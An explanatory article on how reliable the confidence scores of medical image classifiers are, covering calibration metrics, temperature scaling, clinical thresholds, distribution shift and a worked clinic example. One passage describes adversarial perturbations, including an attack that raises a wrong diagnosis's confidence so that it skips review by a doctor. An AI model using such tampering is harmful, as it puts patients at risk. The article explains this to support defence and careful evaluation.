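# Confidence scores in medical AI: reliability for clinical decisions and vulnerability to attack

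## What is a confidence score, and how is it used in medicine?

A confidence score is the number that a classifier attaches to its predicted label, usually between 0 and 1. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "healthy", or photographs of the retina into several eye diseases. Most medical image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from thousands of examples with known answers. A classifier might label an X-ray "pneumonia" with a score of 0.92, and clinics use that score to decide whether to act on the label, order another test or pass the case to a doctor. The score looks like the probability that the label is correct, but it may not match how often such labels are actually correct.

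### From an image to a number

The last layer of a network produces one raw number per category, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and their sum isn't fixed. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With K categories, the probability of category k is p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where z_k is the logit for category k.

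Suppose a model gives an X-ray a logit of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for fluid around the lung and 0 for healthy. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "pneumonia" and the confidence is 0.67. With only two categories, the softmax reduces to the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90, and a gap of 4.4 gives 0.99.

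Training guarantees that a network's largest probability equals its chance of being right only in an ideal case. It penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this penalty, averaged over the whole population, reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A real network trained on a limited supply of images has no such guarantee, and the exponential makes the problem worse by turning small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network that reads handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given pure random noise.

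Not everyone computes "confidence" in the same way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, found three formulas in use. The first takes the largest probability in the model's output. The second rescales that probability so that pure guessing scores 0. The third is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the categories. For a two-category output of 0.9 and 0.1, the three formulas give 0.90, 0.80 and 0.53. With two categories, they all rank cases in the same order, but with three or more, the entropy formula can rank them differently. "Confidence score" usually means the largest probability, which is also the value that calibration refers to.

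### The chance of disease is a different number

A classifier might assign an X-ray a 3% probability of disease and label it "healthy". Its confidence in that label is then 97%. Both figures describe the same output, and anyone who mistakes one for the other will draw the opposite conclusion about the patient.

The Turkish chest X-ray program hChestXR gives each of eight findings a "confidence score" from 1 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as positive, according to *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*. A low score for a collapsed lung therefore suggests that the lung has not collapsed, rather than that the label is uncertain.

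The cut-off for flagging a patient doesn't have to be 0.5. JF CXR-1, a Chinese program for tuberculosis, returns a disease score between 0 and 1, and its manual calls for further tests above 0.35, as *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports. A patient with a score of 0.40 is flagged even though "no tuberculosis" would be the more likely label if the score were a probability. This can be sensible because a missed case of tuberculosis usually does more harm than an unnecessary test.

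When a disease is rare, a program can be highly confident that people are healthy, and usually be right, without being able to detect the disease. *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, part of the World Health Organization's tuberculosis guidelines, reports that typically under 5% of people in screening programmes have tuberculosis. A program that labelled every X-ray "no tuberculosis" with 95% confidence would therefore typically be right at least 95% of the time, but would never find a single patient with the disease.

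### What clinics do with the number

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to show it to a doctor. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes this practice in the emergency department of Mardin Training and Research Hospital in Turkey, where hChestXR analyses each X-ray on arrival and displays a coloured box around the suspicious area with the score beside it. The doctor can accept or ignore the result. Outsiders may have trouble checking how reliable such a score is, though. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* studied hChestXR on 920 patients but could not analyse its calibration, because scores of 50 or below were not available to the researchers.

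A threshold determines which scores lead to action. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, ran a mobile tuberculosis screening site in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. The program CAD4TB scored each chest X-ray, and anyone who scored above the cut-off was referred for a sputum test. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose that cut-off. The site's radiologists had been referring about 35% of people, so the team started at 25, slightly below the score that would have matched that rate. Within two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, more than the laboratory could handle. The team raised the cut-off to 28 and, about eight months later, to 32.

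At a cut-off of 28, 15.2% of the people whom the software referred and the laboratory tested were positive for tuberculosis. If the score had been a percentage chance of a positive test, that figure would have been at least 28%. The score was still useful for balancing missed cases against laboratory workload, because people with tuberculosis tended to score higher than people without it.

A cut-off that works well for one group of patients can work badly for another. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a Korean program developed on X-rays of adults, scores each finding from 0 to 100 and counts a score of about 15 or higher as positive. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran it on X-rays of 958 children and found that a cut-off of 44.5 worked best. The higher cut-off raised specificity, the share of healthy children the program cleared, from 82.3% to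 92.4%, but lowered sensitivity, the share of sick children it caught, from 87.5% to 80.0%. The team chose and tested the new cut-off on the same children, so the results probably make it look slightly better than it is.

In automatic sorting, the score determines who looks at a case, or whether anyone does. The largest test of this is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, software scored each mammogram in one half of the trial from 1 to 10 for cancer risk; one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The other half had the standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women found after a clear screening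 in the software group and 1.76 in the other. The software group's result met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sorting.

ChestLink, a European product, reports and signs off chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal, and no radiologist reads them, as Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains. All other X-rays go to the radiologists' worklist. If ChestLink wrongly labels an X-ray "normal" with a high confidence score, no radiologist checks the result.

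### A clinic with a threshold of 0.9

In a hypothetical clinic, a classifier reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 900 right. The clinic accepts the classifier's answer when the confidence is at least 0.9 and sends every other case to a doctor.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (confidence at least 0.9) | 800 | 784 | 16 | 2% |
| Deferred to a doctor | 200 | 116 | 84 | 42% |
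| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Selective prediction means accepting only the answers whose confidence scores are above a threshold, and deferral means passing the rest to a clinician. Coverage, the share of cases in which the clinic accepts the model's answer, is 80% here. Selective risk, the error rate among those accepted answers, is 2%. Deferral sends 84 of the classifier's 100 errors to doctors, who must also read 116 X-rays that it classified correctly. The clinic accepts the other 16 errors because the classifier gave them high confidence scores.

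### Three separate properties

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct predictions. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The clinic's 800 accepted cases are 98% correct, so the scores match the frequency overall if they average 0.98. If they average 0.91, the classifier is underconfident on these cases, meaning that its accuracy is higher than its average confidence. Underconfidence matters when a clinic sets a threshold, because correct predictions can fall below it. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports a classifier with an accuracy of 93.8% and an average confidence of 65.1%. Its highest probability for any image was 0.716, so a clinic that required 0.9 would accept none of its predictions.

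Ranking is how well the scores place right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. The clinic's scores rank well, as the gap between 2% and 42% shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would get 50%. Their digit reader reached 97%, even though its scores were poor as probabilities, with an average confidence of 86% on wrong answers.

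A score can be well calibrated without ranking cases well, and vice versa. If every score in the clinic were halved, the ranking would stay the same (a threshold of 0.45 would accept the same 800 cases), but the scores would be badly calibrated. If all 1,000 X-rays instead received a score of 0.9, calibration would be perfect, since 900 of the answers are right. But the score would be useless for deferral because the clinic would accept every case, including the 100 errors.

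A single network's softmax score reflects ambiguity in the image but not gaps in what the network has learned, such as a kind of patient missing from its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews several methods that try to capture both. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, and the disagreement among their predictions for a case measures uncertainty. For example, *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* used the variance across five trained models as each patient's uncertainty score. Dropout sampling needs only one network, which processes the same image many times with a different random set of its units switched off each time, and the spread of the answers measures uncertainty. It often requires no new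 training, but de Jong and colleagues warn of a hundredfold increase in computation at the time of use, which may be too much for continuous monitoring of the heart or brain. They also recommend using a plain network's probabilities as the baseline that these methods should beat.

Here, a confidence score is robust if it stays the same when someone tampers with the input. The standard way to tamper is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output. An attacker who knows the network can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel pushes the output in the desired direction, then adjust every pixel slightly. Each adjustment is invisible, but their combined effect can change the output. Early attacks aimed to change the label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that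 changes the confidence but not the label. The target network had correctly labelled one photograph "tank" with high confidence and had mislabelled a pair of binoculars "tank" with low confidence. After the perturbation, both labels were the same, but the binoculars had a higher score than the tank. In the X-ray clinic, a similar attack could take one of the 84 wrong answers that would have been sent to a doctor and raise its confidence from 0.60 to 0.93. The clinic would then accept the wrong diagnosis without a doctor seeing the X-ray.

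## Does 90% confidence mean nine in ten predictions are right?

Nine in ten predictions with 90% confidence are right if the classifier is calibrated, but many medical classifiers are not. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and P̂ is the confidence score. In other words, among all the cases with a confidence of p, the share with a correct label must also be p.

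This definition covers only the label that the classifier chose. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) also gives a stricter definition, which requires every category's probability to match how often that category is the true one. A classifier can have reliable confidence scores and still give misleading probabilities for the diseases it ranked lower, which matters if a doctor uses those probabilities to decide what else to rule out.

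Researchers estimate calibration by grouping cases with similar confidence scores and comparing each group's average confidence with the fraction of its predictions that are right. They can't check calibration exactly because a test set might contain only one X-ray with a confidence of 0.8137, and one right or wrong label doesn't show how often predictions with that score are right.

### Measuring the gap

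A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The usual diagram doesn't show how many cases each group contains, so a point far below the diagonal may represent only three patients.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size:

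ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in group m and n is the total. In the hypothetical X-ray clinic, which accepts the classifier's answer at a confidence of 0.9 or more, suppose the scores average 0.98 for the accepted cases and 0.70 for the deferred ones.

| | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
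| Deferred | 200 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.024 |

The classifier made 84 mistakes on the deferred cases, 40% more than the 60 its scores imply, even though its ECE of 0.024 looks excellent. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 70%" on one of these X-rays will trust the label too much. When the stakes are high, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group. Here it is 0.12.

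The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require grouping the predictions. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right label and 0.81 for a wrong one. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) explain in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* that the Brier score penalises both poor calibration and a poor ability to tell cases apart.

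If every X-ray in the clinic had its group's mean confidence, the Brier score would be 0.067. Lowering the scores of the deferred X-rays to 0.58, their true accuracy, would improve it to 0.064. Giving all 1,000 X-rays a score of 0.9 would reduce ECE to zero but worsen the Brier score to 0.090. Brier scores from different papers are hard to compare because some authors score only one outcome and others add up the squared errors for every category.

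### Why networks become overconfident

Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training keeps raising its confidence because this still reduces the logarithmic penalty. The penalty for a correct answer is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. The network makes more mistakes on new images, but its confidence scores stay high.

Guo and colleagues saw this in 2017 in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% even as its probabilities got worse. They also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, and in networks with weaker weight decay, a training rule that keeps a network's weights small, but they did not claim that any of these features caused the errors. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026)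 treats overfitting as only part of the explanation, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration doesn't steadily worsen as models grow.

### Correcting the scores with one number

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. For the X-ray with logits of 2, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The label stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

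Developers choose T by running the trained network on labelled cases it hasn't seen and picking the value that minimises the logarithmic penalty. Fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting. But Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no mistakes on those cases, which can happen when there are too few of them, the best T is zero, which pushes every score to 100%. They suggest keeping T at 1 or above so that the correction can never raise confidence.

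A single temperature also can't fix the clinic's scores. If there are two categories and each X-ray has its group's mean confidence, lowering the deferred cases' confidence from 0.70 to 0.58 takes a temperature of about 2.6. That would also lower the accepted cases' confidence from 0.98 to 0.82, so the clinic would accept no cases at its threshold of 0.9. The temperature that best fits all 1,000 cases is only about 1.07. It lowers the deferred cases' confidence from 0.70 to 0.69 and raises ECE from 0.024 to 0.026.

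In *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) used two temperatures for this reason, 0.87 to sharpen some predictions and 2.99 to flatten others. They also changed the training penalty to discourage confident mistakes. On chest X-rays, the changes together more than doubled the difference in average uncertainty between wrong and right answers, from 0.26 to 0.58. This is evidence that the uncertainty scores better separate wrong answers from right ones, but it doesn't measure whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

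### Medical classifiers err in both directions

The networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found underconfidence in newer ones tested on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence scores were too low, giving it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016.

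Recent medical studies report both overconfidence and underconfidence. *DUET-Net*, a study of brain tumour scans, found an overconfident network and fitted temperatures of 1.28 to 1.48 on three datasets. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) used the same kind of scan but fitted temperatures of 0.58 to 0.68, which raise confidence. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* fitted 0.86 on retinal scans. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (Albzour and Lam, 2026), a study of 962 cervical cell images, the best network was right 99.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.073, so its scores must have been mostly too low.

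The six skin cancer networks in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* were probably underconfident, although the paper describes them as overconfident. All six fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence scores, and this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Images | Study | Scores before scaling | ECE before | ECE after |
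|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, three datasets | *DUET-Net* | Too high | 0.041–0.072 | 0.013–0.023 |
| Brain scans, nine training runs | Asare | Too low | 0.035–0.062 | 0.030–0.043 |
| Retinal scans | *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* | Too low | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| Skin images, six networks | *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework* | Probably too low | 0.041–0.077 | 0.027–0.038 |
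| Cervical cells, three networks | Albzour and Lam | Too low | 0.073–0.085 | 0.004–0.013 |

One likely cause of underconfidence is label smoothing, a training technique that Asare used. It trains the network to give the correct category a score of, say, 90% rather than 100% and to spread the rest over all the categories, which discourages extreme scores. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* also gives label smoothing as a possible reason for its classifier's low scores. The classifier's ECE was 0.289, almost exactly the difference between its accuracy and its average confidence.

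The improvements in the table are real but less certain than they look. Asare's ECE fell in eight of nine runs, but the Brier score got slightly worse in eight and didn't improve in the other. The networks were 98–99% accurate on the images used to fit the temperature but only about 95% accurate on the test images, so the correction raised their confidence scores too far. Also, 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Accuracy was only 90–92% on test images without duplicates or shared patients, and calibration is probably worse on those images too.

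Albzour and Lam's results have a different weakness. They fitted each temperature on roughly 115 images, and their best network made only 3 errors in all 962 test predictions. Some of those calibration sets probably contained no errors at all, a situation Mattei and Loureiro warn about.

Hekler and colleagues tested calibration on 780 breast ultrasounds, 10,015 images of skin lesions, 109,309 retinal scans and 5,586 chest X-rays of children. Correction methods helped about as much on the skin images as on everyday photographs, but less on the other three types. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image, were better calibrated on all four types than transformers, which compare patches from across the image. The difference was less clear on Asare's brain scans, where the networks' ECE values overlapped after scaling.

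A correction that works well for one group of patients may fail for another. Poyrazer and colleagues reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.014–0.022 on retinal photographs from India, but the same temperature-scaling values did not work on photographs from France.

### Why a few percentage points can change treatment

Suppose that treating a healthy patient does harm F, the cost of a false positive, and leaving a sick patient untreated does harm N, the cost of a false negative. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and no treatment has an expected cost of p × N. Treatment is worthwhile when the first cost is smaller, which means when

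p > F / (F + N).

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.10 as a common threshold in ovarian cancer diagnosis for deciding whether to send a patient for specialised surgery.

The clinic doesn't treat a patient with a disease score of 0.08, but it should if the patient's true risk is 0.15. Among 100 such patients, 15 have the disease, so leaving them all untreated causes a loss of 15 × 9F, or 135F. Treating all 100 would cause a loss of 85F, from the 85 who are healthy. The model's confidence in the label "healthy" is 92% when it should be 85%, an error few people would find alarming.

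The same error of 0.07 is harmless away from the treatment threshold. A patient with a score of 0.60 and a true risk of 0.67 gets treated either way. ECE counts both errors equally, so a clinic can't use it to judge whether its decisions are sound. For that, the clinic needs to know whether the scores are accurate near its own threshold.

If the scores rank patients correctly, a clinic can compensate for poor calibration by moving the cut-off, much as Médecins Sans Frontières did for tuberculosis in Manila. To find the cut-off that matches a true risk of 0.10, the clinic still has to follow up local patients, including some below the current cut-off, and count how many had the disease, which amounts to recalibrating the score at one point.

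### What the average leaves out

ECE depends on how the researcher groups the cases. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 200 deferred X-rays have a confidence of 0.80 and 50 correct predictions, while the other 100 have a confidence of 0.60 and 66 correct predictions. As one group, the 200 still have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.58. Splitting them into these two groups raises ECE from 0.024 to 0.036, because the underconfident cases no longer offset some of the overconfidence. Splitting groups can never lower ECE on the same cases, but very small groups create gaps by chance. In a group of one, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would seem poorly calibrated.

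The way predictions are grouped by confidence can change which model looks better calibrated. Asare compared groups of equal width, such as 0.8 to 0.9, with groups that each hold the same number of cases. After scaling, a transformer called ViT-L/16 had a lower calibration error than the convolutional network EfficientNetV2-M with equal widths (0.031 versus 0.037), but a higher one with equal numbers of cases (0.037 versus 0.035). The uncertainty around these figures is larger than the differences, so neither network is clearly better calibrated.

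Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, criticise ECE for giving too little weight to errors at high confidence. When accuracy is 0.05 below confidence, the gap adds the same amount to ECE at any confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, 50% of the answers are wrong instead of 45%. At 0.95, 10% are wrong instead of 5%, twice as many as the scores imply. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), for example, found that temperature scaling barely changed ECE on chest X-rays from a different hospital system but consistently raised confidence in wrong predictions.

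Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose an alternative, the calibrated size ratio. It is the sum of 1 / (1 − confidence) over all wrong answers, divided by the number of cases. A mistake at 0.70 confidence adds 3.3 to the sum, while one at 0.98 adds 50. The ratio should be close to 1 for a calibrated classifier and higher for an overconfident one.

In the X-ray clinic, the 16 accepted errors contribute 800 and the 84 deferred errors contribute 280, so the ratio is 1,080 / 1,000, or 1.08. Chance alone would typically move the ratio by about 0.20, so the test does not detect the overconfidence in the deferred cases. Errors among the accepted cases are rare but heavily weighted, and they add too much random variation. For the deferred cases alone, the ratio is 1.40 with a typical variation of 0.11, which clearly indicates overconfidence.

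The ratio does much better on the problem it was designed for. If the accepted cases were 96% right instead of 98%, the number of errors that no doctor sees would double from 16 to 32. ECE would rise only to 0.040, but the ratio would rise to 1.88, exceeding 1 by more than four times the typical variation.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also tested the ratio on 15 datasets, most of them not medical. Isotonic regression, a popular correction that replaces scores with a rising series of steps, increased the number of datasets with strong signs of overconfidence from 2 to 10. The method can give a whole step a score of 100% because every case on it happened to be right during fitting. The ratio provides a useful warning of this, but it is also very sensitive to single errors. In a set of 1,000 cases, one wrong answer at 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio, so one X-ray with a mistaken reference diagnosis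 could make a sound classifier look dangerous.

### Rare diseases and subgroups

Neither ECE nor the calibrated size ratio shows which patients have unreliable scores. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease and their scores are all 0.30 too high, they add at most 0.015 to ECE. Of Albzour and Lam's 962 cervical images, for example, 612 were negative and only 74 showed carcinoma. Their networks labelled every negative and low-grade image correctly, and these easy cases dominated the ECE. All the mistakes were confusions between high-grade lesions and carcinoma. The networks' reliability diagrams were erratic because some groups held so few images that their accuracy was 0% or 100%.

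Calibration errors in two subgroups can also cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.90 to 100 men and 100 women, and is right for 95 of the men and 85 of the women. Overall, 180 of 200 labels are right, so calibration looks perfect. But the women's error rate is 15%, three times the men's. *Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* introduces a method that finds such groups, which it calls patient profiles, by looking for attributes shared by patients for whom a model is less reliable. Checking calibration separately for each group is simpler, but someone has to think of the right groups beforehand and have enough patients in each.

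### From a group to one patient

Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes two figures to help doctors judge how far to trust an individual prediction. The local predictive value is the share of correct predictions among earlier cases with a similar confidence score. The credible predictive value uses Bayesian statistics to combine that share with the model's overall predictive value, so that a handful of unusual cases can't dominate the result.

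The local value works as intended when there are many similar cases. For a deferred X-ray at the clinic with a score of 0.70, the doctor would see that the prediction was right in 116 of 200 similar cases and would read 58% instead of 70%. With only five similar cases, the local value could easily be 40% or 100%.

The credible value is steadier, but it can also mislead. Suppose it starts from the classifier's overall accuracy of 90% and gives this the weight of ten cases. If two of five similar cases were right, the credible value is (9 + 2) / (10 + 5), or 73%, and if all five were right, it is 93%. Both are well above 58%, because the starting point comes mostly from easy X-rays that the clinic would have accepted anyway. With 200 similar cases, the starting point hardly matters and the credible value is 60%. Cabitza reports that the method gave more stable estimates on benchmark medical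 images. A doctor can at least treat a large difference between the two values as a warning that little evidence supports the score.

Both values describe a group of cases that share a confidence score but may differ in age, symptoms or scanner. Matching on more characteristics makes the group more relevant to a patient but smaller, and no set of characteristics gives that patient's one true risk.

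Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the type of model, how it handled measurements such as tumour size, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients. They applied all the models to the same 100 patients. When only the random sample varied, training on 10,000 patients instead of 400 narrowed the typical spread of a patient's risk estimates from 0.22 to 0.04. When all four factors varied, the typical spread was still 0.39 with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 0.99.

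On average, 11% of the models differed from the majority on whether a patient's risk was above 0.10, even though the models performed well across the 100 patients. The larger training sets were synthetic copies of real data, and the models used six clinical measurements instead of images, so the figures may differ for X-ray classifiers. Barreñada and colleagues still consider such models worth using, because a treatment rule can improve results across many patients even when an equally good model would lead to different treatment for some of them.

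## Does the score keep its meaning in another hospital?

A score that is well calibrated in one hospital can be badly wrong in the next, even if it ranks patients equally well in both. The cause is distribution shift, a difference in patients, equipment or disease rates between where a model was developed and where it is used. The disease may be rarer or more common, the images or records may look different, or doctors may diagnose and treat it differently. Detecting the problem requires external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from somewhere else. Many developers skip this step. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies reported it.

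### When the disease is rarer or more common

Suppose a classifier gives a patient a disease score of 0.80, and the score is calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. Bayes' rule shows what the same score means elsewhere:

odds of disease after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often sick patients get this score as healthy patients do. Before the scan, the odds of disease are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A probability of 0.80 after the scan means odds of 0.80 / 0.20, or 4, so the likelihood ratio is 4 / 0.25, or 16.

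If a screening clinic installs the classifier and only 2% of its patients have the disease, the odds before the scan are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 16 gives 0.327, or a probability of about 25%. The classifier still reports "disease, 80%", although the patient is three times as likely to be healthy as sick. In a specialist hospital where half of the patients have the disease, the same score would correspond to a 94% probability of disease.

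This calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both places, and that patients without the disease also look the same. The assumption can fail in screening, which finds disease earlier, when the signs are fainter. It can also fail in a specialist hospital, where many patients without the disease have other conditions.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) studied 30 medical image tasks and found that calibration got worse as the disease rate moved further from the original one. Temperature scaling couldn't correct this. With two categories, it can move scores towards or away from 50% but not across it, so it can't change 80% to 25%. Adding the same constant to the gap between the two logits for every patient does work. In this example, the constant is the logarithm of 0.0204 / 0.25, or about −2.5.

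To calculate the constant, the clinic needs its own disease rate. The journal version of the study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that software can estimate the rate accurately without any labelled local cases. A simple method uses the share of patients the classifier flags. If it catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, a clinic where it flags 11.6% of everyone has a disease rate of (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2%. But this method, like Bayes' rule, assumes that the classifier's 90% and 10% rates stay the same at the new clinic. If it wrongly flags 11% of healthy patients there, the estimate rises to 3.2%, even though the true rate is still 2%.

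Developers can cause a similar error themselves by training a network on extra copies of the rare cases. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a network that detects a weakly pumping heart from electrical recordings. On 4,092 external cases, its average predicted risk was 28.4%, but only 8.7% had the condition. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, lowered the average to 8.6% and left the same patients flagged. The team fitted both numbers on its own development data, which worked because the error came from training rather than from the new patients.

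### When the images look different

A new scanner, tissue stain or imaging protocol can raise some patients' scores and lower others', so no single constant corrects them all. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) tested four classifiers that separate benign breast tissue from abnormal tissue. In cross-validation on the development slides, the classifiers caught about 95% of the abnormal slides and cleared about half of the benign ones. With the same thresholds at another hospital, they flagged nearly every slide, so they missed almost no abnormal slides but cleared only between 0% and 7% of the benign ones.

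Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, checked whether networks stay confident when they miss a tumour completely. These networks perform segmentation, outlining the tumour by giving each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of being tumour, so the study's numbers don't transfer directly to classifiers. The researchers trained three types of network on CT scans of 103 patients with treated liver cancer and tested them on 133 patients from two other collections. Small tumours were the main problem. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the 118 patients in the larger test collection.

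The table shows each network's highest probability anywhere in the scan, averaged over the cases where its outline missed the tumour entirely.

| Network | Smaller collection (15 patients) | Larger collection (118 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| State-space, which processes the scan as a sequence | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The transformer gave probabilities close to 1 even when it was completely wrong. In one patient with a 127 mL tumour, it outlined the spleen instead, with a probability of 0.999. Kutlu and colleagues describe the other two networks as hesitant when wrong, but this is partly a result of how they counted failures. A network marks a voxel as tumour only if it gives that voxel a probability above about 0.5. In 22 of the convolutional network's 34 failures in the larger collection, it marked nothing, so its highest probability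 could not have been above about 0.5. In the other 12, it marked healthy tissue as tumour, but the low average across all the failures hides those cases.

The transformer may have needed longer training, which the team didn't test. Starting from an encoder pretrained on 5,050 CT scans didn't help.

The convolutional and state-space networks were overconfident in the larger collection and mostly underconfident in the smaller one. Lowering their scores to suit the first hospital group would therefore have made the scores worse for the second, although 15 patients is a small basis for that comparison. The transformer's probabilities were close to meaningless in the smaller collection, where about 6% of voxels were tumour whether it had given them a probability of 5% or 90%.

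### Why an unfamiliar image can get a high score

The softmax divides 100% among the network's categories. If those are "pneumonia" and "healthy", the network cannot output "neither", even for a photograph of a cat. That alone doesn't explain high confidence, since the network could give each category 50%.

The rest of the explanation is how the network calculates its logits. The last layer multiplies the features it receives, such as the strength of a white patch, by fixed weights and adds up the results to get each logit. Training sets the weights so that the logits suit the training images, but it doesn't limit the logits on other images. If an unusual scanner setting doubles the strength of every feature in an X-ray, the gap between the two logits roughly doubles too. A confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.99, though the image contains no more evidence of pneumonia. At five times the strength,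 the confidence is 0.99998. A network can therefore become more confident as images become less like those it was trained on, which is one way a digit reader can be 91% confident about random noise.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues looked for remedies in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) by training 420 networks on eight tasks. Four of the tasks used medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides), each with a real change of scanner, stain or patient group. For a single network, the most reliable remedy was adding photographs of unrelated textures to the images used to fit a correction such as temperature scaling. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images was enough. The correction probably learns to lower confidence because the network can't classify a texture correctly.

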